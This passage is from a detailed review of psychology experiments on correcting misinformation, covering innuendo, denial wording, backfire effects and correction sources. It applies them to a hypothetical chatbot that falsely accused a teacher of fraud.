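Cohen and colleagues propose a different contrast, which is how much else readers knew about the person. Their participants saw two posts about each of many people, whereas John's readers saw more than two dozen statements about one man. Once the claim about the affair is corrected, John's readers can still base an opinion on details such as his singing in the car and doing well at the quiz night, while someone reading about the ninth politician in a row has only a biography, an accusation and a correction. Wegner and his colleagues similarly suggested in the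 1980s that denials do less damage to people the reader knows well. Vell is closer to the politicians in this respect, at least for a parent who has never met her. But the experiments with John also differ from those with politicians in the people, the accusations, the measures and the statistical power, so the amount of other information is only a plausible explanation.

### What readers work out for themselves

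A parent who reads that Nora Vell committed fraud may conclude that she is dishonest, and so would mark unfairly or lie at a parents' evening. The correction "Nora Vell has no conviction for fraud" removes the reason for those conclusions but does not contradict them.

*Why Corrections (Partly) Fail* (Van Huijstee, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments, with 263 Americans and 429 Dutch adults, that used a news article about a fictional fraud. A correction reversed readers' belief in the fraud more easily than it reversed what they had inferred about the accused person's character and likely behaviour. The second experiment found this across several correction formats. Van Huijstee's dissertation, *As a matter of fact, facts don't always matter*, concludes that studies measuring only belief have probably overestimated how well corrections work. Her work also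 indicates that false accusations are harder to correct than false praise, according to VU Amsterdam's *Misinformation leaves lasting impression even after correction* (2026).

Everyone in the first of these experiments read the fraud article, so it had no unexposed comparison group. The experiments with John did have one, and the results of two of them match the findings of van Huijstee and colleagues. Retracting the affair story left 6% of its effect on reliance and 20% of its effect on likability. For the dog story, the figures were 12% and 20%. The tree story again showed no such pattern.

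Readers sometimes infer an accusation that the text never states. For *The continued influence of implied and explicitly stated misinformation in news reports*, Rich and Zaragoza (2016) wrote a story about a jewellery theft from a couple's house while the couple were on holiday. In the first experiment, as described in Pacific Standard's *The Unique Danger of Implied Misinformation*, 357 students read the story as 13 short bulletins. One version said that the couple's son might have taken the jewellery box. Another mentioned that he was paying off gambling debts but never accused him. About half the readers then learned that he had been away on business and couldn't have done it. After 20 minutes of other tasks, everyone answered questions such as how the thief had got into a locked drawer.

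The correction reduced suspicion of the son in both versions, but much less among people who had read only the hint. The same thing happened in another experiment, when the correction also pointed to someone else as the thief. A further experiment found that readers of the hint were no more likely than the others to disbelieve the correction. Rich and Zaragoza hypothesize that these readers had inferred the son's guilt themselves, which gave them a richer version of the story and perhaps made them slower to abandon it.

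Attempts to repeat this have had mixed success. Reynolds (2020), in *Why Does Misinformation Persist?*, used the same theft and looked at 288 people who had read a correction and could remember it. Those who had read the hint were somewhat more inclined to think the son guilty (a correlation of .18), a difference not found among people who had read no correction. When people had to agree or disagree quickly with statements about his guilt, the difference was too small to be significant. Connor Desai and Reimers found that hints resisted correction in the warehouse fire story. In a story about a van crash that early reports blamed on a drunk driver, a correction worked well against both the hint and the open accusation. That's encouraging for anyone falsely accused, but the study had only 115 participants in eight groups, one of which had 11 people.

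The son's alibi also wasn't very convincing. Rich and Zaragoza's readers rated their belief in it at about 3 on a scale of 1 to 6. When asked how the son could have been involved, some of Reynolds's participants wrote accounts in which the alibi was true but he was still guilty, for instance because he had sent friends to steal the box while he was away. Reynolds tried a stronger correction, with several witnesses and video surveillance, but it didn't significantly change the advantage of the hint.

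A chatbot can also imply an accusation without stating it. Suppose the chatbot had told the parent that Vell left her last school shortly before auditors found money missing, when in fact no money was missing. "Vell has no conviction for fraud" would be true but would leave that false claim uncorrected. A correction would have to say that no money was missing, because the parent drew her conclusion from the claim that it was.

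### Two days and two weeks later

Vell might worry that the company took too long to correct the claim. *Correcting Misinformation in News Stories* (Rich and Zaragoza, 2020) compared corrections made minutes after a false report with corrections made two days later, and found no evidence that the delay made them less effective. But in all three experiments, belief in the false report rose again over the two days after the correction, even though people still remembered reading the correction. Cohen and colleagues, who measured opinions of the candidates rather than belief in the claims, found no such growth between half an hour and two days.

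Chae, Groeling and Song ran the largest study of longer periods, following 6,983 people through two preregistered experiments on fact-checks (*Time is the fire in which message effects burn*, 2026). The fact-checks made beliefs more accurate at once, but most of the improvement was gone within two weeks. They also looked for lasting damage to attitudes, which Thorson calls "belief echoes", and found none. The experiments tested fact-checks in general, not retractions of accusations against private individuals, so the two-week figure may not apply to Vell.

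Yonsei University's *Longitudinal dynamics of fact-checking and misinformation correction* (2026), a summary by Song's research group, attributes the fading less to people forgetting the correction than to it no longer coming readily to mind. In the second experiment, simple reminders to think about accuracy made the corrections' effects last significantly longer. Such a reminder needn't mention Vell or fraud.

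## Experiments on the wording of a correction

Someone correcting what the parent read about Nora Vell can choose whether to repeat the word "fraud", whether to call Vell "innocent" or "not guilty", and whether to explain how the mistake happened. Communicators have long passed on firm advice about these choices, but few experiments support it, and some of those did not compare two wordings of the same correction.

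### A resignation with and without a reason

In *Displacing misinformation about events* (2015), Nyhan and Reifler tested whether a denial works better when it comes with another explanation for the event behind the accusation. They randomly assigned 1,000 US respondents to four groups in October 2012 and had them read short news dispatches about Don Swensen, a fictional Alaska state senator.

The control group read that Swensen had resigned, was refusing to comment and had left the area with his family. The innuendo group also read that a grand jury or prosecutor had just charged one of his biggest donors, that the donor might have implicated Swensen in a bribery scandal, and that one of his staff had been shredding documents.

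The denial group read all of that, followed by a report of a press conference on Swensen's front porch. He denied that he was resigning because of a bribery investigation, said he was leaving for personal reasons, and produced a letter from prosecutors confirming that they had not charged him and were not investigating him. The fourth group read the same denial with a better reason for the resignation. A university had hired Swensen as its next president several weeks earlier, and he had to keep quiet until the current president announced his departure.

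Everyone then did some word puzzles, to clear their short-term memory, and answered questions about Swensen. The table gives the average answers.

| What the group read | Likely that he broke the law (1 to 5) | Opinion of him (1 to 6) | Likely that he resigned over an investigation (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resignation only | 2.86 | 2.75 | not asked |
| Innuendo | 3.65 | 2.17 | 3.46 |
| Innuendo, then denial and letter | 3.41 | 2.36 | 3.21 |
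| Innuendo, then denial, letter and new job | 2.93 | 2.83 | 2.87 |

The innuendo raised belief in lawbreaking by 0.78 points (the averages in the table are rounded). The denial didn't backfire, but even with a letter from prosecutors it undid about 30% of that increase, leaving belief 0.55 points above the control group. When the denial also mentioned the new job, it undid about 90% of the increase, cutting belief by 0.72 points relative to the innuendo group and leaving no significant difference from the control group.

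These figures use weights that adjust only for chance variation in how many people landed in each group. Nyhan and Reifler repeated the analysis with survey weights, which make the sample resemble the US population more closely, and some of the differences lost significance:

- The denial no longer significantly reduced belief in lawbreaking compared with the innuendo alone.
- The new job no longer significantly improved on the denial for people's opinion of Swensen, or for belief that he had resigned over an investigation.

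The advantage of the new job over the plain denial shrank from 0.48 to 0.36 on lawbreaking but stayed significant. On the investigation rumour, it fell from 0.34 to 0.16. Survey weights make estimates less precise, which accounts for part of the change, but the estimates themselves also fell.

FORRT's *Displacing Misinformation about Events*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists a 2026 attempt by Andreychik and colleagues to replicate the experiment with newly collected data, but gives no outcome. The attempt was part of SCORE, a programme that repeated studies from across the social sciences. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports that about half of the 164 papers in the programme replicated, and that the median effect fell from a correlation of 0.25 to 0.10. These results are a reason to expect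 the true advantage of the new job to be smaller than 0.48, though they don't show whether this particular experiment replicated.

Nyhan and Reifler think the new job filled the gap that a plain denial leaves in a reader's mental model of events. The job may also have been evidence against the rumour, because if the university hired Swensen weeks before his donor was charged, he can't have resigned in reaction to the charges. Nyhan and Reifler concede that such a flattering job could have improved people's opinion of him, but see no obvious reason for it to affect belief in lawbreaking. One possible reason is that readers expect a university to check for corruption before it appoints a president. A less flattering explanation with no date, such as a partner's job in another city, would better test whether filling the gap is enough.

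The numbers probably don't apply to a teacher. People who had read no accusation still rated the likelihood that Swensen had broken the law at 2.86, close to "moderately likely", presumably because he was a politician. Even the group that learned of the new job rated the investigation rumour at 2.87 out of 4, just short of "somewhat likely".

### Repeating the accusation or leaving it out

On the blog Shaping Tomorrow's World, the psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky recalls that he and his colleagues once advised communicators to correct a myth without mentioning it. A communicator following this advice would say that vaccinations save lives instead of saying it is a myth that vaccines cause autism.

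People who warn about repetition often cite an unpublished study by Skurnik, Yoon and Schwarz, which tested a flyer of myths and facts about the flu vaccine. Half an hour after reading it, people mistook 15% of the myths for facts but only 2% of the facts for myths. Swire, Ecker and Lewandowsky (2017), in *The Role of Familiarity in Correcting Inaccurate Information*, point out that this measure isn't available for people who hadn't read the flyer, and they might have believed even more of the myths. The flyer's readers had a worse attitude to the vaccine afterwards than people who hadn't seen it, but Swire and colleagues note that this could reflect prior feelings about vaccines rather than familiarity with the myths.

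Ecker, Hogan and Lewandowsky tested the advice more directly in 2017. According to Shaping Tomorrow's World's *Can Repeating False Information Help People Remember True Information?*, 60 undergraduates read pairs of news stories, and in half of the pairs the second story retracted something in the first. The retractions came in three wordings. A real wharf collapse in Massachusetts, which early reports placed at the wrong company's wharf, shows how they differ:

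- "The wharf was used by Channel Fish."
- "Contrary to earlier reports, the wharf was used by Channel Fish."
- "The wharf was used by Channel Fish, not Cape Ann Ice, as earlier reports said."

Students then answered questions that required them to reason about the story. The retracted claim influenced them most after the first wording and least after the third, which repeated the claim. *Reminders of Everyday Misinformation Statements Can Enhance Memory* describes two experiments with a similar result, each with 96 people. Reading a false news statement again just before its correction could improve memory for the correction and belief in it, at least in the short term.

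So a company that writes to the parent should say which claim was false. "An earlier answer about Nora Vell contained an error" leaves the parent to guess whether the error was the claim of fraud or the name of the school. But all the students had read the false report first, and Ecker and his colleagues still advise against unnecessary repetition, because it could do more harm than good to someone who doesn't already believe the claim.

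The result is also hard to apply to Vell because every retraction in the experiment said what had really happened. Flynn and Li, in *Reminders and repetition of misinformation*, therefore describe the finding as one about corrections that provide an alternative explanation. The students could replace the false account with a true one, but the parent can only say that the conviction never took place. The experiment doesn't show whether repeating the false claim helps a bare denial.

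### Affirming a fact or negating a myth

If people forget the "not" in a denial, it might be safer to tell them what is true instead of denying the false claim. Swire and colleagues are often cited in support of this, and their results partly fit it.

In two experiments, participants rated their belief in 20 common myths, such as the idea that liars give themselves away by their body language, and 20 true statements. They rated each statement from 0 to 10, learned whether it was true, and then rated it again immediately, half an hour later or a week later. The first experiment had 93 students, and the second had 109 people aged 50 to 87, some of whom waited three weeks to rate the statements again.

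Both kinds of message worked well at first. A week later, people still believed the facts about as strongly as they had after half an hour, but their belief in the myths had begun to rise again. It stayed below its starting level, so this wasn't a backfire effect. Between one week and three, belief in the facts and belief in the myths moved back towards their starting levels at about the same rate, so the advantage of the facts stopped growing.

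Swire and colleagues attribute the one-week difference partly to familiarity, which leads people to the right answer about a fact and the wrong one about a myth.

This comparison used different statements, though, rather than the same information worded as an affirmation for one group and as a negation for another. The result therefore can't show that the parent would remember "Nora Vell has a clean record" longer than "Nora Vell has no conviction for fraud". In a direct test, separate groups would each read one of those sentences and answer questions about it a week later.

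The experiments compared short and long explanations fairly because they used both for the same statements. The short version only labelled the statement as true or false. The long version added three or four sentences on why a myth was wrong or where it came from. Belief changed slightly more after the long explanations, and the benefit was greatest after a delay. But among people over 65, long corrections of myths did no better than short ones.

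### "Innocent" and "not guilty"

Mayo and colleagues ran their experiments in Hebrew, using descriptions of personality traits. The phrases "I am not guilty" and "I am innocent" in their paper's title are an illustration, and the experiments did not compare them. Their memory test does include a relevant comparison, however, because participants read some descriptions in a positive form and others in a negative one.

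For traits with an obvious opposite, people recalled the meaning correctly after five minutes in 91% of cases when the description didn't use "not" ("Jim is cold") and 83% when it did ("Jim is not warm"). Using the opposite therefore improves recall by perhaps eight percentage points. People forget the "not" far more often when a trait has no opposite, but then the writer can't reword the correction this way.

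The claim about Vell is that a court convicted her of fraud, and "convicted of fraud" may not have a clear opposite, as "guilty" does. Mayo and colleagues counted a trait as having an opposite only if more than 80% of people in a pretest came up with the same one. A company could run that check on "convicted of fraud" in an afternoon. Many people would probably say "acquitted" or "innocent", but "acquitted" would be a new falsehood, since Vell never stood trial, and "innocent" may make a reader wonder who thought she was guilty. "Clean record" is less likely to raise that question, but it sounds odd when nobody has asked about a record.

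Some companies might prefer to print the accusation with a label, as fact-checkers do, for example "Nora Vell was convicted of fraud: FALSE". Mayo and colleagues tested something similar by showing some descriptions on a red background, which participants knew meant the description was untrue. For traits without an opposite, people lost the negation in 30% of cases with the red background and 45% with the word "not". For traits with an opposite, they lost it in 19% of cases with the red background and 10% with "not". These results slightly favour a label for a claim like the one about Vell, but the participants were students who had to attend to the colour to do the task, and a parent skimming a page might read only the accusation.

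Mayo, Schul and Rosenthal (2014) reported that negating something can weaken people's memory of it, so denying a claim may not always preserve it. This would help Vell if people forgot the fraud claim.

### Whether "the system made this up" counts as an explanation

Swensen really did resign, and he could announce the true reason. An invented accusation often has no true event behind it, so the company can't offer a better account of what happened. It can still explain why its chatbot made the claim, if only by saying "The system made this up."

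Connor Desai and Reimers ran the closest test with written material in their 2022 experiments. One group of people who read a story about a warehouse fire learned only that the report of flammable materials was false. A second group also learned that the report was an honest mistake, and a third that it was a deliberate lie. All three corrections cut references to the false cause to about a third of the level without a correction, and neither explanation detectably improved on the plain correction.

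The estimates were imprecise. Readers who heard about the mistake referred to the false cause 0.89 times as often as those who read the plain correction, with a 95% interval from 0.56 to 1.32. The explanation could therefore have prevented 40% of the remaining references or increased them. A second experiment, which added a story about a van crash, again found no difference, but it divided only 158 people among eight groups.

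Explaining where the false report came from could work better for Vell than it did in the fire experiment. There, the explanation still left the fire without a cause, but in Vell's case the false report is the only thing that needs explaining.

Connor Desai and Reimers also describe an earlier study by Green and Donahue (2011), which told readers that the author of a false report had either "made it up" or got it wrong through a mix-up. Readers thought worse of the author who had made it up, but the story continued to influence their beliefs equally in both cases. That author was a person with possible motives. People might find it easier to dismiss a claim from an AI model, which has none, or they might assume that the model's claim must have come from somewhere.

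Swire and colleagues had more success with their long corrections, some of which explained where a myth came from. Their example of a detailed correction addresses the claim that listening to Mozart raises a child's IQ. It could point out that a popular book misrepresented the research and that the original study hadn't tested infants or measured IQ. Connor Desai and Reimers suggest that their own explanations may not have been detailed enough. If so, "the system made this up" is probably too short, and the company should add what it checked, such as the court records for 2019. Such details are also evidence that the claim is false, so if they made a correction work better, that wouldn't prove that readers had needed an explanation of the claim's origin.

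Experiments with deepfakes are closer to the case of AI models, though they use video instead of text. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings*, showed people a fabricated video of someone confessing to a crime or a moral lapse. Some viewers first saw a warning that this particular video was a deepfake. Across three experiments with a total of 673 people, the warning reduced the video's effect on judgements of guilt but didn't remove it, even among viewers who said they believed the warning. Some of them may have answered as they thought the task required, since they had watched a confession and were then asked about guilt. Clark and Lewandowsky say they can't rule out explanations of this sort.

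Clark and Lewandowsky found that a general warning about deepfakes didn't make viewers any more likely to think the video was fake, but it did lower their ratings of guilt. The equivalent warning for a chatbot would be "Language models sometimes generate false statements". It might help Vell a little, but it would do so by making people doubt accusations in general, including true ones.

Discrediting the accuser doesn't seem to add much to a warning that a video is fake. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* describes experiments with a fake video of a witness accusing someone else. In one experiment, some viewers also heard a voiceover that undermined the witness's credibility, but it did not make the warning more effective. People may still dislike the person shown in a fake video after a correction convinces them it is fake. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade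 political reputations* reports that fact-checks of fake videos lowered belief in the footage but did not repair the politicians' reputations, although most of the bad feeling had faded by the end of the week.

None of these experiments showed people a written accusation from a chatbot and then compared a plain denial with one that added "the system made this up". That experiment would be cheap to run. Readers would see the claim about Vell and then one of three replies: a denial alone, a denial that called the claim an invention, or a denial of the same length as the second with a neutral sentence added. Another group would read no accusation. The researchers should ask about Vell's character as well as the conviction, and ask again after a week.

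### One clarification in four versions

Suppose the company's standard reply to the parent is "Sorry for any confusion. There is no evidence that Nora Vell was convicted of fraud." The table shows this reply rewritten for someone who has already seen the accusation.

| Rewritten clarification | Finding that bears on it |
|---|---|
| "We said that a court convicted Nora Vell of fraud. That is false. She was a witness at the trial, and our system confused her with the defendant." | Nyhan and Reifler's readers dropped an accusation more fully when they learned what had really happened. Ecker, Hogan and Lewandowsky got their best results by repeating the false claim beside the true one. |
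| "Nora Vell teaches maths at a secondary school." | Stating only the true information worked worst in the experiment by Ecker, Hogan and Lewandowsky. |
| "Nora Vell has a clean record." | Mayo and colleagues found that people remember a positive description better than a negated one. Affirmed facts held up better than negated myths for a week in Swire and colleagues' experiments, but those were different statements. |
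| "Our system made up the claim that a court convicted Nora Vell of fraud. We checked the court's records and found no case against her." | Connor Desai and Reimers found no detectable gain from a brief account of a claim's origin. Swire and colleagues found a small gain from longer explanations. |

The second version is probably even weaker than the experiment suggests. The students read a new fact that was incompatible with the old one, whereas a person can teach maths and also have a conviction for fraud. The third version avoids the word "fraud", but a parent who wants to know whether the chatbot was wrong has to infer that it was.

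The first wording has the best evidence, but the company can use it only if Vell was a witness. If nobody knows where the claim came from, the fourth is better, perhaps with "made up" softened to "we can find no source for". If the company guessed at the claim's origin instead, it would be publishing a second invented story about her.

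## Experiments with readers who first meet the accusation in the correction

Suppose a second parent asks the chatbot which subject Nora Vell teaches. Because of the first parent's complaint, the company has set the chatbot to add that Vell has no conviction for fraud. The second parent had never heard the accusation, so she has no false belief for the denial to correct. The relevant experiments compare people who read only a denial with people who read nothing about the accusation.

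### Bob Talbert and the Mafia

In 1981 Daniel Wegner and his colleagues published experiments in which people read newspaper headlines about someone and then gave their impressions of him. According to *There was not, they did not*, a 2017 paper on negation and memory, each headline was an accusation ("Bob Talbert Linked with Mafia"), a question ("Is Bob Talbert Linked with Mafia?"), a denial ("Bob Talbert Not Linked with Mafia"), or a neutral statement. People thought worse of the man after the question or the denial than after a neutral headline. This is the innuendo effect, in which a question or denial that names an accusation without asserting it can still damage the person's image.

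According to the 2017 paper, denials and questions may do as much damage as open accusations. In Wegner's own, milder summary, the denial left a better impression than the accusation. That difference matters to an editor choosing between the two headlines. But the second parent would otherwise have read neither, so the relevant comparison for her is with the neutral headline, and the denial did harm compared with that.

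Innuendo also left a bad impression when it came from a source with little credibility. This is some evidence against the theory that readers take a denial as a sign that the newspaper has relevant information, since a disreputable newspaper presumably has less. It fits better with the idea that readers come to associate a name with a crime whether or not they trust the source.

*There was not, they did not* draws on such findings to suggest that a politician who announced that he didn't beat his wife, cheat on her or abuse alcohol should have made no comment at all. That advice goes further than the headlines can support. If his audience had already heard the accusations, they were like the first parent, and experiments with such readers mostly find that a correction helps. The case for silence is much stronger when the audience has heard nothing.

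Gruenfeld and Wyer (1992) studied readers' beliefs rather than their impressions. They found that newspaper headlines denying something nobody had claimed could lead readers to believe it more. Readers expect newspapers to print news, and "X did not happen" is news only if somebody thought X had happened.

*Diana Was Not Involved in the 9/11 Terrorist Attacks!* (Wagner-Egger and Gygax, 2018) followed this up. Its title is an example of an unnecessary denial, since Diana died four years before the attacks. Participants rated the plausibility of 24 statements, eight of them related to conspiracy theories, first with no source and then with either a serious newspaper or a free one named as the source. The ratings depended on how informative the statements were. Wagner-Egger and Gygax discuss this as a "boomerang effect", their term for opinion moving in the opposite direction from the headline.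 Because participants had already read each statement before they learned its source, the study can show what naming a newspaper adds to a denial, but not whether the denial does more harm than saying nothing.

### Trivia, a blue car and a dropped footballer

Ecker and colleagues designed their 2020 experiments to make a backfire effect as likely as possible. They asked 91 people how familiar 48 claims were and kept 12 that hardly anyone knew, half of them true. Each correction repeated a false claim in the style of a social media post and added the word "FALSE" and a red cross. It gave no explanation, because an explanation would have helped people remember the correction.

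In the first experiment, 371 people read the claims, the corrections, both or neither. Those who read something answered questions a week later, when a claim should still feel familiar even if they have forgotten the red cross marking it false. The researchers started with questions that relied on a claim without stating it, because asking people directly whether they believed a claim would have introduced it to the group that had not seen it.

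That first experiment produced a backfire effect, as Prike and colleagues point out, but two follow-ups failed to reproduce it. One varied the delay, and the other varied how mentally occupied people were while reading. Across all 1,718 participants, Ecker and colleagues found substantial evidence against a backfire effect, since people who read only the corrections were no more misinformed than people who read nothing.

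The first experiment's design also makes its only backfire effect hard to interpret. The researchers tested the people who read nothing separately, and gave them only the final test. Everyone else had to come back after a week, and about a fifth didn't. People who return for a second session may differ from people who turn up for one, so the groups might have answered differently even if the corrections had no effect.

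Autry and Duarte (2021), in *Correcting the unknown*, suspected that the earlier tests had used the wrong kind of denial. Readers can easily see why a claim stamped "FALSE" is there, which makes the stamp a licensed negation, but they have to work out why a text says "not" about something nobody has mentioned. Autry and Duarte gave undergraduates a story in which, for example, a man sees a car. Some versions said early on that the car was blue. Later, each version said either that the car was not blue, that it was red, or that it was his neighbour's new vehicle.

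Among students who had never read that the car was blue, those who read "not blue" relied on the idea of a blue car more than those who read about the neighbour. This backfire effect from a standalone correction came from a single story, and it was no longer statistically significant when Autry and Duarte ran a second experiment with six stories. It may have been due to chance, or it may depend on the story. Colour is also an odd test case for accusations, because a reader who has to say something about the car risks little by saying "blue".

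Prike and colleagues tried to remove the oddness of such denials but keep them surprising. They wrote eight news reports and asked separate groups of readers how stereotypical each false cause was and how odd its denial seemed. They used the four best reports in their first experiment, in which 276 people each read four reports: one with only the false claim, one with the claim and a denial, one with only the denial, and one with neither.

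In the football report, the chairman denies that a player called Yasuto Tanaka failed a drug test. In the version without the denial, he says instead that the team still has high hopes of winning the title. Readers then wrote answers to questions such as why Tanaka's season might have been "up-and-down". An answer like "Drugs and sports don't mix" counted as relying on the false claim.

People who had read only the denial did not differ significantly from people who had read neither the claim nor the denial in how often they referred to the false cause (p = .151). The estimate was imprecise, and its 95% interval is compatible with one group making about two and a half times as many references as the other. Both groups made very few, so even that difference would be small in absolute terms. People made more references after a denial only for the budget deficit report and, to a lesser extent,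 the football report. The researchers noticed this pattern afterwards and did not test it.

They suspected that readers distrusted those two denials, so for the second experiment they replaced both reports with ones about a house fire and a car crash. The 604 participants now answered on scales from 0 to 10, about half of them right after reading and the rest a week later. The only test with a week's delay therefore leaves out Tanaka, the closest match to Vell in these experiments.

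Immediately after reading, people who had seen only the denial relied on the false claim less than people who had seen neither the claim nor the denial, by a standardised effect of 0.48. The comparison group could still appear to rely on the claim because the questionnaire mentioned it. Participants judged whether "Black Ice Delays Flights at Houston Airport" would make a good headline, and they divided 100 points between black ice, severe winds, a bomb threat, a staff strike and some other cause. Someone with no idea why the flights were late may well give black ice 30 points, while someone who has just read that it wasn't the cause will give it few or none.

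The result is therefore encouraging for people who will meet the accusation anyway. If the chatbot might repeat its claim about Vell to the second parent next month, an early denial could prepare her for it. The result is less informative about a parent who would otherwise have gone all year without connecting her son's teacher with fraud. Asking her in a survey whether Vell is a fraudster would itself introduce the accusation and could harm Vell, just as the headline that only asked a question about Bob Talbert harmed him.

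After a week, the benefit of the standalone denial had disappeared. The difference was 0.04, and the data were about 12 times as likely if the denial had no effect as under the alternative the researchers compared it with. By then people remembered much less of the reports, scoring 5.5 out of 12 on the memory questions, against 9.6 for those tested immediately. They also relied more on the false causes, even for reports they had read without the original claim. Prike and colleagues suggest that people had forgotten the reports and were falling back on what seemed plausible. If familiarity makes denials backfire, it should have happened then, since a vague memory of "black ice" could have swayed their guesses, but the researchers detected no such effect.

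The third experiment, with another 276 people, compared denials that readers tended to trust with denials they doubted. On the rating scales, the trusted denials lowered reliance by 0.47, almost the same as the immediate benefit in the second experiment. For the doubted denials, about Tanaka and the budget deficit, the data favoured "no effect" by about nine to one. The doubted denials backfired only in the written answers (p = .020).

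The written answers may be closer to ordinary life than the scales are, so they deserve some weight even though their scores start near zero and can only go up. When a parent is deciding whether to trust Vell, fraud either comes to mind or it doesn't. She doesn't divide 100 points between fraud and four alternatives. A written answer records something like whether the idea came to mind, though mentioning an idea is weaker evidence of belief than agreeing with it.

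Evidence for backfire has also weakened outside these experiments. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* (Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson, 2023) repeated a study of 120 people in which a list of vaccine myths and facts had apparently strengthened belief in the myths after a week. With 380 people, the same list reduced misconceptions. The paper also tested a version that gave only the myths, labelled as myths, which should have been the most likely to backfire but didn't. These results remove one of the better reasons for thinking that repetition makes corrections backfire at all, though they don't settle what happens with a new accusation, because most people have heard vaccine myths before.

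### Why the older and newer results disagree

Wegner's experiments with headlines found that a denial harms the person it names, while the newer experiments mostly found no harm. Both findings can be right, because Wegner asked participants what they thought of a person, whereas most of the questions in the newer experiments were about what had happened and why, or about trivia.

A reader could be sure that Tanaka passed his drug test and still like him slightly less because his name appeared in the same sentence as "drug test". The football questionnaire would not have detected that. Thorson found that people who read an accusation and then its correction could stop believing the accusation but still think less of the person accused. This can probably also happen to people who read only the correction.

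The distinction between liking and belief doesn't explain why Gruenfeld and Wyer found that denials could backfire, since they measured belief. Those denials may have backfired because they had no visible point. Prike and colleagues chose reports in which a denial would seem natural. When a star player is missing, people speculate, so it makes sense for the chairman to rule something out. The second parent's chat has no absence to explain, only a question about which subject Vell teaches. The denial there is therefore more like the 1992 headlines than the football report, and the reassuring results may not apply to it.

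The headline and the football report also differ in how much other information they give. The headline gives very little about Bob Talbert, while the football report runs to more than 200 words and includes Tanaka's 150 games for his club and his good performances in cup matches. A short chatbot answer about a schoolteacher is closer to the headline. The innuendo effect may also be smaller than it looked in 1981. Two of the backfire effects in the newer literature appeared in a first experiment and were gone or no longer significant in the next, and the older findings deserve the same suspicion until someone repeats them with a large sample.

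Researchers could help separate these explanations with small additions to the football report. They would ask readers how much they like Tanaka and whether they would trust him, and add a third version in which the chairman brings up drug tests in an article about ticket sales. If both versions with a denial made readers like Tanaka less, but only the article about ticket sales made them more likely to believe the accusation, both explanations would be partly right.

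### How many new readers a correction can afford

A short calculation gives the point at which harm to new readers outweighs the benefit to earlier ones. Suppose that E earlier readers have seen the accusation and now see the correction, which lowers belief in each of them by g on average. The correction also reaches N new readers, and raises belief in each of them by c. The change in total belief is

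$$\Delta = cN - gE$$

If c is greater than zero, total belief rises when

$$\frac{N}{E} > \frac{g}{c}$$

The harm cancels the benefit when there are g/c new readers per earlier reader. If c is zero or negative, the correction can't increase total belief, however many new readers it reaches.

The experiment on Don Swensen, the fictional senator suspected of bribery, gives values for g and c. On a five-point scale for whether he had broken the law, a plain denial lowered belief by 0.23 compared with the innuendo alone, but left it 0.55 above the level among people who had read only that he resigned. Taking 0.23 as g and 0.55 as c gives a break-even point of about 0.4, so a denial like that would do net harm once it reached more than two new readers for every five earlier ones. A denial that also mentioned his new job as a university president lowered belief by 0.72 and left it 0.06 above the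 resignation-only level, which gives a break-even point of 12.

The table also includes the second experiment by Prike and colleagues. The Swensen figures are points on the five-point scale and the others are standardised effects, so only the last column can be compared between the two experiments, and only roughly.

| Correction | g, the fall in each earlier reader | c, the rise in each new reader | New readers per earlier reader at break-even |
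|---|---|---|---|
| Swensen's denial | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.4 |
| Swensen's denial with the new job | 0.72 | 0.06 | 12 |
| Denials in Prike and colleagues, tested at once | 0.89 | −0.48 | None |
| The same denials, tested after a week | 0.39 | About 0 | None, if c is exactly 0 |

The Swensen figures are illustrations rather than estimates, mainly because nobody in that experiment read the denial alone. The value of 0.55 comes from people who first read about the charged donor and the shredded documents. That value might suit someone who learns the whole story from a newspaper article about a retraction, since such articles usually retell the accusation. For a one-line denial, c is probably smaller and the break-even point higher. The experiment was also about a politician rather than a teacher.

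The break-even point of 12 is also uncertain because the estimate of 0.06 for c was not significantly different from zero. Since g and c must sum to the 0.78 that the innuendo had added, any error in c causes an equal and opposite error in g. If c were really 0.16, g would be 0.62 and the break-even point would fall to about 4, and if c were zero, there would be no break-even point.

The reassuring result after a week is similarly fragile. Prike and colleagues' interval for the standalone denial still includes a rise of 0.07 among new readers. A rise that large would cancel out the 0.39 benefit to earlier readers once the denial reached between five and six new readers for each earlier one. The data are good evidence that a denial doesn't backfire badly on the average new reader, but they don't show that a correction is harmless when new readers outnumber earlier ones ten to one.

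The rule is harder to satisfy when the audience is large. In the invented Vell example, a retraction cut belief from 60% to 25% among earlier readers but reached 100 new readers for each of them, so a rise in belief of only 0.35 percentage points among the new readers would cancel the benefit. An experiment would need about 63,000 readers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 5.35%, whereas Prike and colleagues' largest experiment had 604 people in total.

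No company will run that experiment before correcting a claim about a teacher, but it does have some control over who sees the correction. If it writes only to the people who received the false answer, N is zero and the correction can't raise anyone else's belief. If three people received the false answer and 60 others ask about Vell over the following year, a denial attached to every answer reaches 20 new readers per earlier reader, which is above both Swensen thresholds. Earlier readers count only if they see the correction, so if just one of the three comes back and reads it, the ratio is about 60.

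The rule gives every reader equal weight, but Vell would care more about some readers than others. She might accept slight suspicion from a hundred strangers in return for convincing her head teacher, who can dismiss her. The rule also covers only belief, though the same calculation works for how much readers like her, with separate values of g and c. The headlines about Bob Talbert suggest that c is above zero for liking. If so, even a denial that every new reader believes has a break-even point for how much people like her.

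## Experiments on who makes the correction, including the chatbot itself

The correction about Nora Vell could come from the chatbot that made the claim, the company that runs it, another AI system, or the court that supposedly convicted her. The court has the best information. The chatbot can reach the parent soonest, perhaps before she repeats the claim to anyone, but it has just been wrong about Vell.

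### Trust and expertise

Psychologists divide a source's credibility into expertise, the ability to get things right, and trustworthiness, the willingness to report what one believes. Guillory and Geraci tested both in 2013 with a story about a politician seen taking a bribe. Retractions from trustworthy sources worked better, while expertise made no difference. But the "experts" included the accused politician and his campaign manager, who knew about the events and had an obvious reason to lie.

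In *Can you believe it?*, Ecker and Antonio (2021) separated trustworthiness from expertise more cleanly. Students read news reports, such as one that blamed a mining company's pollution for dead fish in a river. Someone later stated that the mine had caused no contamination. The researchers had asked other people to rate possible speakers, such as a water department biologist or a mine employee, so that they could vary the two qualities separately. The table shows how much students relied on the false cause afterwards, on a 0–10 scale.

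| Who retracted the claim | Experiment 1 (53 students) | Experiment 2 (68 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Students never read the claim | not tested | 3.13 |
| Nobody | 5.31 | 4.93 |
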